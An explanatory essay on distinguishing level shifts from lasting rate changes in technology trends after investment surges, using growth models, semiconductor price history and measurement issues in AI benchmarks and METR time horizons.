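# Telling level shifts from lasting rate changes in technology trends after investment surges

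## Level shifts, rate changes and doubling times

Many technologies improve by a fairly steady percentage each year for decades. The yearly improvement often quickens during an investment surge, a period in which government or company spending on a technology grows much faster than before. A surge can alter the technology's long-run course in two ways. In a level shift, the technology returns to its old rate of improvement but keeps a fixed lead over its old course. In a rate change, it continues to improve at a faster rate, so its lead keeps growing. The two look alike during the surge but are far apart ten years later.

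### Performance on a log scale

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year grows exponentially, which is hard to read on a linear axis, where equal distances stand for equal amounts. Transistor counts are the best-known case. The average microprocessor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, according to Our World in Data's *Moore’s law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts*. That is between 24 and 25 doublings in 50 years, or one every 2.03 years. On a linear axis, the last doubling would fill the upper half of the chart, and the first forty years would lie almost flat along the bottom. Growth would seem to take off suddenly near the end, although the growth rate had hardly changed.

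A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios. The step from 1,000 transistors to 2,000 is as tall as the step from one billion to two billion, so steady exponential growth becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A bend in the line means that the rate of improvement has changed. *What is Moore's Law?* (Our World in Data, 2023) points out that Intel co-founder Gordon Moore used a logarithmic scale for his original 1965 graph of chip complexity, which had only a handful of data points.

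Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, write the cost of a technology at time t as p(t) = p(0)·e^(μt), where μ is the yearly rate of change. Taking logarithms gives log p(t) = log p(0) + μt, a straight line with starting level log p(0) and slope μ. The line is straight in any base, but base 2 is convenient because each unit is one doubling, so two units are a factor of 4 and ten are a factor of about 1,000.

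The doubling time is the time a measure takes to double, and a constant doubling time is a straight line on a log scale. For slow growth, the doubling time in years is roughly 69 divided by the yearly percentage growth. The economist Robert Lucas uses this rule of thumb in *On the Mechanics of Economic Development* (1988) to calculate that, at the growth rates of 1960 to 1980, Indian incomes would double every 50 years and South Korean incomes every 10. For faster growth, it is easier to count doublings per year. Half a doubling a year (about 41% growth) is a doubling time of 24 months, and one doubling a year is a doubling time of 12 months. Doublings per year can also be averaged directly, unlike doubling times. The average of 0.5 and 1.0 doublings a year is 0.75, which is a doubling time of 16 months, whereas averaging 24 and 12 months gives 18.

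*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reports exponential improvement in every technological domain studied and calls the pattern a generalized Moore's law. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) cites work by Magee and colleagues in which improvement rates range from 3.1% to 65% a year across domains, with each domain's rate roughly constant over time. Compounded yearly, those two rates give doubling times of about 23 years and 17 months.

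Costs follow the same pattern, except that they fall. In 2013 dollars, a watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall of about eleven halvings. Farmer and Lafond, who studied the costs of 53 technologies, point to exceptions. The price of coal has fluctuated for 150 years with no long-run trend, and the cost of American nuclear power has mostly risen. They also found several clear breaks in trends, but these were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. A straight line is therefore a reasonable first guess for a technology that has long followed one, and a bend in it deserves an explanation.

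### Changes of level and changes of slope

The distinction between level shifts and rate changes comes from economic growth theory. Lucas separates "growth effects", which change an economy's growth rate along its long-run path, from "level effects", which raise or lower the path without changing its slope. In the standard model he reviews, saving has only a level effect, so a thrifty society ends up richer than an impatient one but grows no faster in the long run.

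Lucas notes that a level effect can arrive gradually, which matters for investment surges. If a country removes an inefficiency that reduces output by 5%, and the gain is spread over ten years, growth runs about half a percentage point higher for those ten years and then drops back. Anyone who looked only at those years might mistake the faster growth for a growth effect. A technology can likewise go through a temporary speed-up, a period of faster improvement that ends with a return to the old rate and leaves a level shift.

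In *Segmented regression analysis of interrupted time series studies in medication use research*, Wagner, Soumerai and colleagues (2002) divide a series into segments at known dates and give each segment a level, its value at the start, and a trend, its slope. Their example comes from New Hampshire, where in 1981 the state's Medicaid programme, which pays for poorer residents' health care, stopped reimbursing more than three prescriptions per patient per month. Among patients who took several drugs, the average fell at once from about five prescriptions to fewer than three. It was flat both before and after the cap, so only the level changed. They measure the effect by comparing the fitted value with a counterfactual, the value the old level and slope would have produced without the cap. Six months after the cap began, the fitted value was 2.8 prescriptions and the counterfactual was 5.2.

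The New Hampshire drop took a month. Spending on laboratories and factories takes longer to have an effect, so a technology's level shift usually appears as a temporary speed-up instead of a sudden jump. The software company Estima lists three standard shapes in its guide to tests for breaks in trending series: a "crash", where the level jumps and the slope stays the same; a "join", where the slope changes with no jump; and a "full break", where both change. A temporary speed-up consists of two joins, because the slope rises when the surge begins and falls back when it ends. The new trend line then runs parallel to the old one and above it, as it would after a jump.

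The early history of the computer chip provides a real example of a downward rate change, caused by the permanent loss of one source of improvement. The number of components on the most complex chips doubled about every year from 1959 to 1975, growing some 65,000-fold. In *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975) attributed a factor of about 20 to larger chips, about 32 to finer lines, and the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverer design of circuits and devices. These factors equal 4.3, 5 and 6.6 doublings, or about 16 doublings in 16 years. Moore expected clever design to yield at most another factor of four and then give out, while chip size and line width continued to improve as before. Those two sources alone had supplied 9.3 doublings in 16 years, a doubling time of about 21 months. He forecast that by about 1980 the count would take roughly two years to double.

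### A surge with four possible endings

An invented series makes the arithmetic easy to follow. Take a technology whose performance grows by 0.5 doublings a year, a doubling time of 24 months and close to the real record for transistors. Then comes a four-year investment surge, during which performance grows by 1.0 doubling a year. The dates of the surge come from the spending figures alone. (If faster improvement defined the surge, a surge that led to a lasting rate change would never end.) Once the surge is over, the technology follows one of four paths:

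- On the 0.5 path, growth goes back to 0.5 doublings a year. The speed-up was temporary and leaves a level shift.
- On the 1.0 path, growth stays at 1.0. This is a rate change, and the doubling time has fallen to 12 months for good.
- On the 0.75 path, growth settles at 0.75, a doubling time of 16 months. Part of the speed-up lasts.
- On the 0.25 path, growth drops to 0.25, a doubling time of 48 months, until the technology is back on its old line. After that it grows by 0.5 again.

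During the surge the technology gains four doublings instead of the two it would have gained at the old rate. The two extra doublings make performance four times what it would have been.

A factor of 4 is hard to judge without knowing how fast the technology normally improves, so it helps to convert the gain into time. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that collected historical jumps in technology, measures a jump by how many years the previous trend would have needed to make the same progress. In its worked example, a measure stands at 600 and has been rising by 2 units a year. Five years later it reaches 800. That is 100 years of progress in 5 years, so the technology is 95 years ahead. In the invented series, four doublings at 0.5 a year would have taken eight years. They took four, so at the end of the surge the technology is four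 years ahead of its old trend. In general, the lead in years is the number of extra doublings divided by the old yearly rate, here 2 ÷ 0.5.

The number of years of progress a level shift represents depends heavily on the old rate of improvement. A fourfold gain equals about 45 years of progress for a technology that improves by 3.1% a year, less than three years for one that improves by 65% a year, and eight months for a measure that doubles every four months.

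AI Impacts counts only jumps of more than ten years, measured from one data point to the next. The invented surge would not count, because with yearly data each point is only one year ahead of the value expected from the old trend. The method suits sudden jumps. Measuring the lead over the old trend in years is also useful for a surge spread over several years, but the ten-year threshold is not.

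What happens to the four-year lead depends on the path. The table gives performance in doublings since the start of the surge.

| | Surge ends | 4 years later | 8 years later | 10 years later | Lead over the old line after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old line, no surge | 2 | 4 | 6 | 7 | none |
| 0.25 path | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | none |
| 0.5 path | 4 | 6 | 8 | 9 | 4 years |
| 0.75 path | 4 | 7 | 10 | 11.5 | 9 years |
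| 1.0 path | 4 | 8 | 12 | 14 | 14 years |

On the 0.5 path, the lead stays at four years permanently. On the 0.25 path, the technology loses a quarter of a doubling each year against its old line, so the 2 extra doublings are gone after eight years. In that case, the surge brought some progress forward but added nothing in the long run, although users had better technology in the meantime. On the 1.0 path, the lead grows by a year every year. Ten years after the surge, the 0.5 and 1.0 paths differ by 5 doublings, a factor of 32.

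The 0.75 path combines a rate change with a level shift, and the size of the level shift depends on the date at which it is measured. At the end of the surge, the technology is 2 doublings above the old line, which can all be counted as a level shift. But if the lasting part of the speed-up, 0.25 doublings a year, began when the surge began, it accounts for 1 of those doublings, and only the other is a level shift. Both descriptions fit the same points, so a claim about the size of a level shift needs a date whenever the slope has also changed.

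### Why the surge itself cannot settle the matter

All four paths are the same line until the surge ends. This is obvious from the way the example is built, but it is easy to forget when looking at a real chart that has just turned steeply upward. The two-break version of the model that Wagner and colleagues use makes the reason exact. Write performance, in doublings since the surge began, as

y = 0.5·t + 0.5·a + c·b

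where t is the time in years since the surge began, a counts the years since its beginning and b the years since its end, and each of a and b is zero until its count starts. The number c is the change of slope when the surge ends: zero on the 1.0 path, −0.25 on the 0.75 path, −0.5 on the 0.5 path and, until it meets the old line, −0.75 on the 0.25 path. While the surge lasts, b is zero, and so c·b is zero whatever c may be. More frequent or more precise measurements during those four years would pin down the slope of 1.0 more closely and still leave c entirely open.

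A forecaster in the middle of a surge still has to assume something about c, and common forecasting habits imply an assumption about it. Researchers at AI Impacts generally start a new trend at the third data point when a faster mode of growth seems to have set in. This is sensible for describing history, but using it to forecast the invented series means extending the 1.0 slope, which predicts 14 doublings by ten years after the surge. If the series follows the 0.25 path instead, there are only 7 doublings and the forecast is too high by a factor of 128. A forecaster who assumed that growth always returns to its old rate would do well on the 0.5 path but would be too low by a factor of 32 on the 1.0 path.

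Evidence about c has to come from the years after the surge, from earlier surges in other technologies, or from knowledge of what the money bought, since only some kinds of spending have effects that outlast the spending. The years after the surge provide the most direct evidence, but it builds up slowly. After one year, the 0.5 and 0.75 paths differ by a quarter of a doubling, or about 19% in performance, which ordinary scatter in the measurements can easily hide.

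With real data, the analyst has to start with the spending: when it surged, when its growth slowed, and whether it went into things that could plausibly change the slope. The next step is to choose a performance measure and build a series that uses it consistently before, during and after the surge, because a change in the measure can look like a change in the trend. Fitting trends and testing for breaks is worthwhile only after that, and the test results mean little until the analyst knows how noisy the series is and how many years of data after the surge are needed to tell a level shift from a rate change. The size of any gain depends on the counterfactual trend, the path without the surge. In the invented series this is the old line, but in a real one it has to be estimated. Before pooling several surges, the analyst also has to correct for selection, since people remember the surges that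 preceded spectacular results. Forecasting AI doubling times from past surges comes last, because errors in every earlier step carry over into the forecast.

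## How a burst of spending can raise the level or the rate of progress

Whether a technology keeps its faster pace after a surge depends on how research turns into progress. Economists describe this with an ideas production function, an equation in which the speed of progress depends on the amount of research and on how far the technology has already come. The economist Charles Jones, in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), proposed the version that is now standard:

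dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is the level of the technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip, and dA/dt is the amount it gains per year. E is research input, for example the number of researchers at work. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent λ (lambda) governs the effect of extra input. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. With λ = 0.5 they make it only 41% faster, because they partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β (beta) governs how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as the technology advances. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

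growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

If A doubles while E stays the same, the growth rate falls by a factor of 2^β. With β = 1 it halves.

Money enters the equation only through E. If companies double their research budgets but mostly bid up the salaries of the same people, E hardly changes, and neither does the speed of progress. An analyst who uses spending to date a surge also has to ask how much extra research the money bought.

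### The long-run rate and the long-run level

Suppose that research input grows at a constant rate g. The technology can grow steadily only if E^λ / A^β stays constant, which means that the top and bottom of the fraction must grow equally fast. The top grows at λ·g and the bottom at β times the growth rate of A. Setting them equal gives

long-run growth of A = (λ/β)·g

The technology's growth tends towards this rate. If A grows faster, the denominator grows faster than the numerator and progress slows. If A grows more slowly, progress speeds up.

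The long-run rate of progress depends on how fast research input grows, while the size of the input determines the height of the trend line. On the steady path, the technology level A is proportional to E^(λ/β), where E is research input. If input steps up m-fold and then grows at its old rate from the higher base, the result is a level shift, in which the technology ends up m^(λ/β) times as advanced as it would have been but improves at its old pace. A lasting rate change requires input to grow permanently faster.

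The ratio λ/β differs greatly between fields. Taking λ as 1, Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, puts β at about 0.2 for computer chips and about 3 for the American economy. At these values, one extra doubling of research input would eventually multiply chip density by 32 (five doublings) but raise the economy's productivity by only 26% (a third of a doubling). Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, apply the function to AI, with A as the efficiency of training algorithms and E as the computing power used for experiments. They use a ratio of about 0.95 in a calculation for OpenAI.

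To keep the arithmetic simple, let λ and β both be 1, and return to the hypothetical technology that normally grows by 0.5 doublings a year. With these values, its research input must also have been growing by 0.5 doublings a year. During a four-year surge, input grows by 1.0 doubling a year, so it ends at four times its old path. The table shows two cases after the surge. In one, input stays at four times its old path and grows at the old rate again. In the other, it immediately falls back to the old path. The table gives growth in doublings a year and the lead over the old trend line in doublings at the end of each period.

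| | Growth, input stays high | Lead | Growth, input falls back | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge (years 1–4) | 0.77 | 1.09 | 0.77 | 1.09 |
| Years 5–8 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Years 9–12 | 0.53 | 1.96 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| Long run | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | none |

If input stays high, the technology has gained little more than half of its final lead when the surge ends, and it gains the rest afterwards. It therefore grows almost as fast in the four years after the surge as it did during it. None of the speed-up lasts in the long run, but an analyst who compared the two periods would conclude that two-thirds of it had lasted.

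If research input falls back after the surge, the lead gradually disappears. The discoveries remain, but researchers have already made the easier ones, so the old amount of research now yields slower progress than it would have without the surge. In this model, a temporary burst therefore leaves no permanent level shift. The lead lasts only if research input stays higher than it would otherwise have been.

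### When a higher level of spending would raise the rate for good

All of this depends on β being greater than zero. If β is zero, progress does not make further percentage gains any harder, and the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ. An m-fold step in research input then multiplies the growth rate by m^λ for as long as the input stays high. If input later returned to its old path, the growth rate would too, but A would remain higher than it would have been without the step. If input kept growing, the growth rate would keep rising, and A would curve upwards even on a log scale.

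In the models that Jones (1998) reviews in *Growth*, a larger population raises either the long-run growth rate of income or its long-run level. Several influential growth models of the early 1990s predicted the effect on the growth rate. Because economic theory allows both cases, choosing between them takes data.

Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, compared the number of scientists and engineers in research and development with productivity growth. In the United States, the number of these researchers rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. With β = 0 and λ = 1, productivity growth should also have risen about fivefold, but it showed no clear trend. Japan more than tripled its research workforce between 1965 and 1987, and its productivity growth fell. Testing each country separately is unreliable because ideas cross borders, but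 the prediction still fails when the United States, Japan, France and Germany are treated as a single unit, because research rose strongly in all four.

National growth rates are so noisy that a test of this kind would miss a modest change. Jones compared average American growth in income per person before 1929 with growth after 1950 and found a difference of under 0.1 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88. Average growth was near 1.8% a year, so the test could not rule out a doubling, though it would have clearly shown a fivefold rise.

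Jones also tested models in which investment in machines and buildings can raise growth permanently. He estimated that a lasting increase in the share of income invested affects growth for at most eight to ten years. *A Defense of AK Growth Models* disputes this with data going back to the 19th century, in which investment rates and growth rates move together. But a correlation over long periods does not settle the matter. As Jones points out, if the investment rate climbs for 25 years, the temporary lifts from each increase can overlap and raise average growth over the whole period. This dispute is about physical capital, and the evidence on research is separate.

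Single technologies allow a cleaner test because analysts can match the research to what it improves. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If β were 0, meaning that more spending permanently raises the rate of progress, the growth rate of chip density would have risen 18-fold, but it stayed at about 35% a year. They found the same pattern in nearly every field they examined, with values of β as high as 6 or 7 for corn and soybean yields. Chips, with a β of 0.2, come closest to the case in which spending permanently raises the rate, but the evidence clearly contradicts it even there.

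Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the paper objects to the word "harder". Chips had become some 32 million times denser since the early 1970s, so it is no surprise that the next doubling, which adds as much density as all the earlier ones together, takes many more people. The objection to the wording is fair, because with β at 0.2, the exponent 1 − β is 0.8, and each researcher today adds far more transistors per chip than one did in 1971. But the number added per researcher has grown more slowly than the number already on the chip, so the proportional gain per researcher has fallen, and the proportional gain sets the slope on a log scale.

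### How long a level shift can pass for a rate change

When research input steps up, the growth rate of the technology jumps at once and then sinks back. The speed at which it sinks follows from the same equation. Because the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β, it changes each year by a proportion equal to

λ·g − β·(growth rate of A)

On the steady path the two terms cancel. Now let A grow slightly faster than its long-run rate, by an amount d. The expression then equals −β·d, and multiplying it by the long-run growth rate, (λ/β)·g, gives the yearly change in d, which is −λ·g·d. A quantity that shrinks at the rate λ·g halves in

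ln 2/(λ·g) years

Research input has a doubling time of ln 2/g, so with λ = 1, half of the deviation disappears each time research input doubles. With λ = 0.5, halving the deviation takes two doublings.

Research employment in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, grew by about 4% a year between 1981 and 2003. At that rate, deviations take about 17 years to halve. If input grows fourfold a year (g = ln 4, or 1.39), they halve in six months. Whitfill and colleagues also estimate a half-life for AI "on the order of months", and use it to forecast AI progress under slower growth in computing power. Their model leaves out the delay between buying chips and releasing a trained system, so the actual adjustment takes somewhat longer.

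The rule holds for small deviations, and large upward jumps fade faster at first. Jones gives an exact formula for the time the growth rate takes to get halfway back:

t = ln((g₀ + g*)/g₀) / (β·g*)

where g₀ is the growth rate of the technology just after the step and g* its long-run rate. Since β·g* equals λ·g, the formula reduces to the simple rule when g₀ is close to g*. For a long-run rate of 1% and a starting rate of 2%, it gives 14 years if β is 3 and 203 years if β is 0.2. The second figure is so long because, with so low a β, research input has to grow by only 0.2% a year to sustain growth of 1%.

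Chip density has grown 35% a year, so with a β of 0.2 the half-life is about ten years. If chip companies had permanently doubled their research, on top of its usual growth, the doubling time of chip density would have dropped at once from 24 months to 12. It would then have risen to 18 months after ten years and 21 months after twenty, averaging about 17 months over the two decades. The eventual effect would have been only a level shift of five doublings, though most analysts would call the faster growth over those two decades a rate change.

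The American economy may be a real example of level effects holding up a growth rate for decades. Income per person has grown by about 2% a year since 1950. In a rough calculation, Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of this to population growth, which in his model is the only source that can keep raising the number of researchers indefinitely. He attributes 0.7 points to the rising share of people who work in research, 0.5 to longer schooling, 0.3 to a better match of people and resources to jobs, and 0.2 to the rising share of people in work. These last four are level effects because each has a ceiling. For example, the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%, and schooling cannot last longer than a lifetime. The exact split depends on assumptions, including one about how strongly research raises income, but Jones's reading implies that growth will eventually fall far below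 2%.

Lasting rate changes appear just as slowly. American research employment grew by 3.4% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1% a year from 2003 to 2018. If the slower growth is permanent, long-run productivity growth should fall by the same proportion, 38%. If λ = 1 and productivity was growing at its long-run rate in 2003, Jones's formula implies that half of this fall would take about 23 years.

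### What could make the faster pace last

A new research tool that makes every researcher twice as productive has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, so it produces a level shift. Research tools produce a lasting rate change only if they keep improving faster than they did before the surge. This is most plausible where researchers use the technology itself to improve it, as when engineers use computers to design better chips.

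Demand can work in a similar way. A better product sells more, the sales pay for more research, and the research makes the product better still. The size of the effect depends on how strongly progress feeds back into research. Suppose again that λ and β are 1, and that research input would grow by 0.5 doublings a year without this feedback. Suppose also that each doubling of performance brings in enough extra revenue to raise input by another half a doubling. The first 0.5 doublings of progress each year then lead to another 0.25, which lead to another 0.125, and so on, for a total of 1.0 doubling a year. If each doubling of performance adds only a third of a doubling to input, the total is 0.75. These are the 1.0 and 0.75 paths in the earlier invented example.

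If input would grow at a rate n without feedback, and each doubling of A adds θ (theta) doublings to E, the long-run growth of A is λ·n/(β − λ·θ). A surge changes the rate only if it starts or strengthens this feedback, perhaps by making a product good enough to sell for the first time. Feedback that existed before the surge is part of the old trend.

Such demand paid for decades of increasing research effort at Intel, Samsung and their competitors, which kept chip density growing at a steady rate but did not raise that rate. Research budgets cannot outgrow the rest of the economy forever, so a rate change that depends on demand may last for decades and still end. Growing sales can also cut costs through production experience, a separate effect that complicates estimates of the counterfactual trend.

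Once λ·θ reaches β, the formula breaks down and growth keeps accelerating. Jones thinks growth may speed up if machines replace people in producing ideas. Whitfill and colleagues exclude one form of this by assumption, a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI software ever faster without needing more hardware. In their model, computing power limits progress and labour does not, which they acknowledge is contestable. If they are wrong, past surges in other technologies, where people did the research, are a poor guide to AI.

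### What could cause payback

Payback is a period of unusually slow progress that follows a surge and erases some or all of the lead. The invented technology went through payback when its research input fell back to the old path. That kind of payback is gradual, and its speed depends on the half-life. It would take decades in a field whose research input grows by 4% a year, but would be mostly over within two years in one whose input grows fourfold a year.

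The slowdown comes sooner if the surge mainly brought projects forward. A company that finishes five years of planned improvements in two may have little ready for the next three, even if its research budget stays the same. This can happen even when β is zero, because the money changed when the work was done, not how much was done. The technology then returns to its old trend line, as on the 0.25 path.

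Losing skilled people can do more harm. If funding collapses after a surge, researchers may leave for other fields, and research input can fall below the path it would have followed without the surge. Training their replacements takes years, and whatever they knew but never wrote down may be lost. If input stays at half its old path, and λ and β are both 1, the technology eventually falls one doubling below its old trend line. For the invented technology, that would be two years behind the old trend. Employment records help to tell the two kinds of payback apart, since a field that has only brought its projects forward still has its researchers.

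## Choosing the performance measure and building the series

A technology can show a temporary speed-up in one series and a lasting rate change in another, as microprocessors did around 2000. Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel (2006), in *Shifting Trends in Semiconductor Prices and the Pace of Technological Progress*, found that quality-adjusted microprocessor prices fell by about 30% a year from 1988 to 1994, 63% a year from 1994 to 2001 and 40% a year from 2001 to 2004. These rates equal 0.5, 1.4 and 0.7 halvings a year, so most of the speed-up was temporary. But progress in chip manufacturing technology also sped up in the 1990s, and it kept its faster pace until at least 2005, when the data end. The choice between these two series largely determines whether the speed-up looks temporary or lasting, before any statistical test.

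### Prices also depend on profit margins

The price of a product is its cost times a markup, so on a log scale

log price = log cost + log markup

and any change in the markup adds to the trend in cost. Suppose that the cost of an invented product halves every two years, and that the product at first sells for twice its cost. If competition then drives the price down to cost over four years, the price falls by three halvings instead of two, or 0.75 a year instead of 0.5. The markup has little room to fall further, so the price goes back to its old rate. The price series now shows a level shift of one halving, although the technology has improved at the same pace throughout. If margins later recover, the series shows payback.

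Investment surges can reduce margins in this way because they add production capacity. Prices of DRAM, the main type of computer memory chip, fell rapidly from late 1995 to mid-1998, after manufacturers had greatly expanded capacity. Prices then barely changed until late 2000, while the industry consolidated and demand for computers was strong.

Aizcorbe and colleagues used company accounts to separate margins from costs. DRAM prices fell about 15% a year in 1990–1995 and nearly 54% a year in 1995–2001, and shrinking margins at the manufacturer Micron accounted for most of the change. For microprocessors, they found that margins and costs at Intel together explained only about a quarter of the faster fall in prices. They attribute most of the rest to improvements that a transistor count misses, such as built-in cache memory, and to buyers' greater willingness to pay for speed. After 2001,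 rising margins at Intel contributed more to the slower fall in prices than slower cost reductions did, but the reverse is true if the slowdown is dated from 2000.

The result also depends on which margins the analyst measures. In *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, Aizcorbe (2002) used data on Intel's microprocessor business alone and found that its markups shrank substantially. But the company-wide figures in the later paper show a roughly stable markup in the second half of the 1990s.

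Costs are not a clean measure of technology either, because they vary with the scale of production and the mix of chips. Aizcorbe and colleagues therefore also looked at line width, the size of the smallest feature on a chip. The industry counts one technology cycle each time line width shrinks by 30%, which halves the area of a component and so doubles chip density. The cycle averaged three years from 1969 to 1993 and two years from 1993 to 2005, so finer lines alone raised density 1.5 times as fast in the second period. The rate of decline in microprocessor prices, in halvings a year, almost tripled. Intel's production cost per transistor on its leading chips fell by a fairly steady 35% a year from 1995 to 2005. Neither the shrinking of line width nor the fall in Intel's costs slowed in 2001, so the break in prices that year is poor evidence of a break in technology.

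### The choice of scale

Prices and transistor counts have a true zero, so ratios between values are meaningful and a log scale suits them. An AI benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, gives a score between 0% and 100%, so the score has to flatten near the top however fast the models improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one scale by assuming that

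score = σ(α·(C − D))

where C is the capability of the model, D the difficulty of the benchmark and α how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. The research group Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If α is 1 and capability rises by one unit a year from three units below the benchmark's difficulty to three units above it, the score goes 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95%. The yearly gains rise from 7 points to 23 and fall back to 7. On the raw scores, perfectly steady progress looks like a temporary speed-up.

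The combined scale removes this problem, but its zero and unit are arbitrary. This does not affect whether a trend is straight, but it does mean that the scale alone cannot give a doubling time, since a model with an ECI of 150 is not twice as capable as one with 75. To get a doubling time, Ho and colleagues link their scale to the time horizon, a measure from the AI testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes successfully half the time. One unit on their original scale corresponds to about 5.3 doublings of the time horizon.

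Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that no existing measure has a vertical axis on which equal distances stand for equal gains in capability. On the combined scale, the distances come from the assumed S-curve. A different curve for each benchmark could fit the same scores and change the shape of the trend. The time horizon has real units, but the time people need may grow exponentially as tasks get harder, in which case steady gains in ability would produce exponential growth in time horizons. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719 minutes. That increase is larger than all earlier AI progress combined when measured in minutes, and it is 1.3 doublings on a log scale.

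Some conclusions nevertheless hold on any reasonable scale. Changing the scale does not alter the order of the models or the number of months by which one company trails another. It also preserves the ratio of the slopes just before and just after a sudden break. If y is performance on one scale and f(y) is performance on another smoothly rising scale, the slope on the new scale is f′(y) times the old slope. Performance is the same just before and just after the break, so f′(y) is the same too, and a slope that suddenly doubles on one scale also doubles on the other. A change of scale can, however, straighten a gradual bend.

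This reply fails if the scale itself has a kink, and Lewis suspects that both METR's time horizons and the ECI do. METR's test tasks combine very short software steps with much longer tasks. If the long tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up once models have mastered the short ones. Benchmarks released since 2024 also separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. Both measures turn upwards in 2024, but they may share the same distortion rather than confirm each other. Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the data would look much the same if the statistical model had corrected for this difference in sharpness.

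One check is to compare companies that reached the same performance at different dates. A kink in the scale bends every company's line at the same level of performance, whereas a real industry-wide change bends the lines at about the same date. Another check is to refit the data with other curves. An S-curve and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fit the benchmark scores about equally well, explaining 86% and 87% of the variation. In the discussion under his post, Lewis guessed that the speed-up would still appear with a different curve, although he would not take that as proof. He also accepts that the ECI is closer to a true scale than, say, the ECI raised to the 250th power.

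### Record series and release frequency

Analysts often keep only the products that beat all earlier ones. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* adopts a definition of long-run improvement based on such records. Using only record-setting products leaves out cheap or specialised ones that were never meant to advance the technology, but the resulting series moves in steps, which can look like breaks in the trend.

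In the invented example below, a technology improves in the laboratory by a steady 0.5 doublings a year. Its makers release a product every two years in one case, and in the other they switch to yearly releases from year 4, perhaps because a surge has brought in more money. Between releases, the series carries the last record forward. All values are in doublings.

| Year | Progress in the laboratory | Records, release every two years | Records, yearly releases from year 4 |
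|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |

Suppose an analyst fits one line to years 0–3 and another to years 4–7. With a release every two years, both lines have a slope of 0.4 doublings per year, and the second starts 0.4 doublings above where the first would be in year 4. This looks like a level shift worth a year of progress, even though the technology never changed pace. Moving the break one year later turns the shift into a drop of 0.13 doublings. If the break stays at year 4 but releases become yearly from then on, the slope rises from 0.4 to 0.5 and the jump is 0.5 doublings, so the series seems to show both a level shift and a rate change.

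Interpolation replaces the steps with straight lines between consecutive records. In both cases, this recovers the laboratory column exactly, with no break. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares several versions of its data, including one interpolated for this reason.

Interpolation has its own drawback, because it uses the next record to fill in the years before it. If a breakthrough in year 4 had lifted that year's product to 4 doublings, interpolation from the year 2 record would put year 3 at 2.5, a full doubling above the truth. The series would then show a two-year speed-up starting before the breakthrough instead of a sudden jump in year 4. Interpolation also gives no values after the latest record, where an analyst studying a recent surge most needs them.

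Frequent releases can also raise records through luck, and interpolation does not correct for this. If measured performance scatters around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.5 doublings, the best of two products a year will on average measure 0.28 doublings too high, and the best of eight will measure 0.71 too high. Going from two releases a year to eight therefore raises the yearly best by an average of 0.43 doublings without any technical progress. A series that takes the best product from several companies has the same problem when more companies enter.

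### Changes in the measuring instrument

In January 2026, METR enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 AI models again. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, or about 26% more doublings a year. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4, an early model, fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for the much newer GPT-5 rose by 55%. The sets of models behind the two trends differed slightly, but most of the change in doubling time came from the new set of tasks. *METR time horizons now 10x year* took the update as confirmation that progress had sped up in 2024, but the confirmation is weak because METR mostly measured the same models again with an overlapping set of tasks.

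Remeasuring old models at least keeps the series consistent. Had METR used the new tasks only from GPT-5 onwards, the change of tasks alone would have added 0.63 doublings at that point, or almost three months of progress at the new rate. METR could not retest the earliest models, so its trend from 2019 joins old estimates to new ones. The joined series' doubling time stayed at 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. In November 2026, METR changed its tasks again, to far longer and more open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

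A measurement error distorts a trend most when it affects old and new products differently. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the estimates of how long people need for each task. A systematic error in these estimates could move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version because the whole line moved up or down. He could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which would change the slope.

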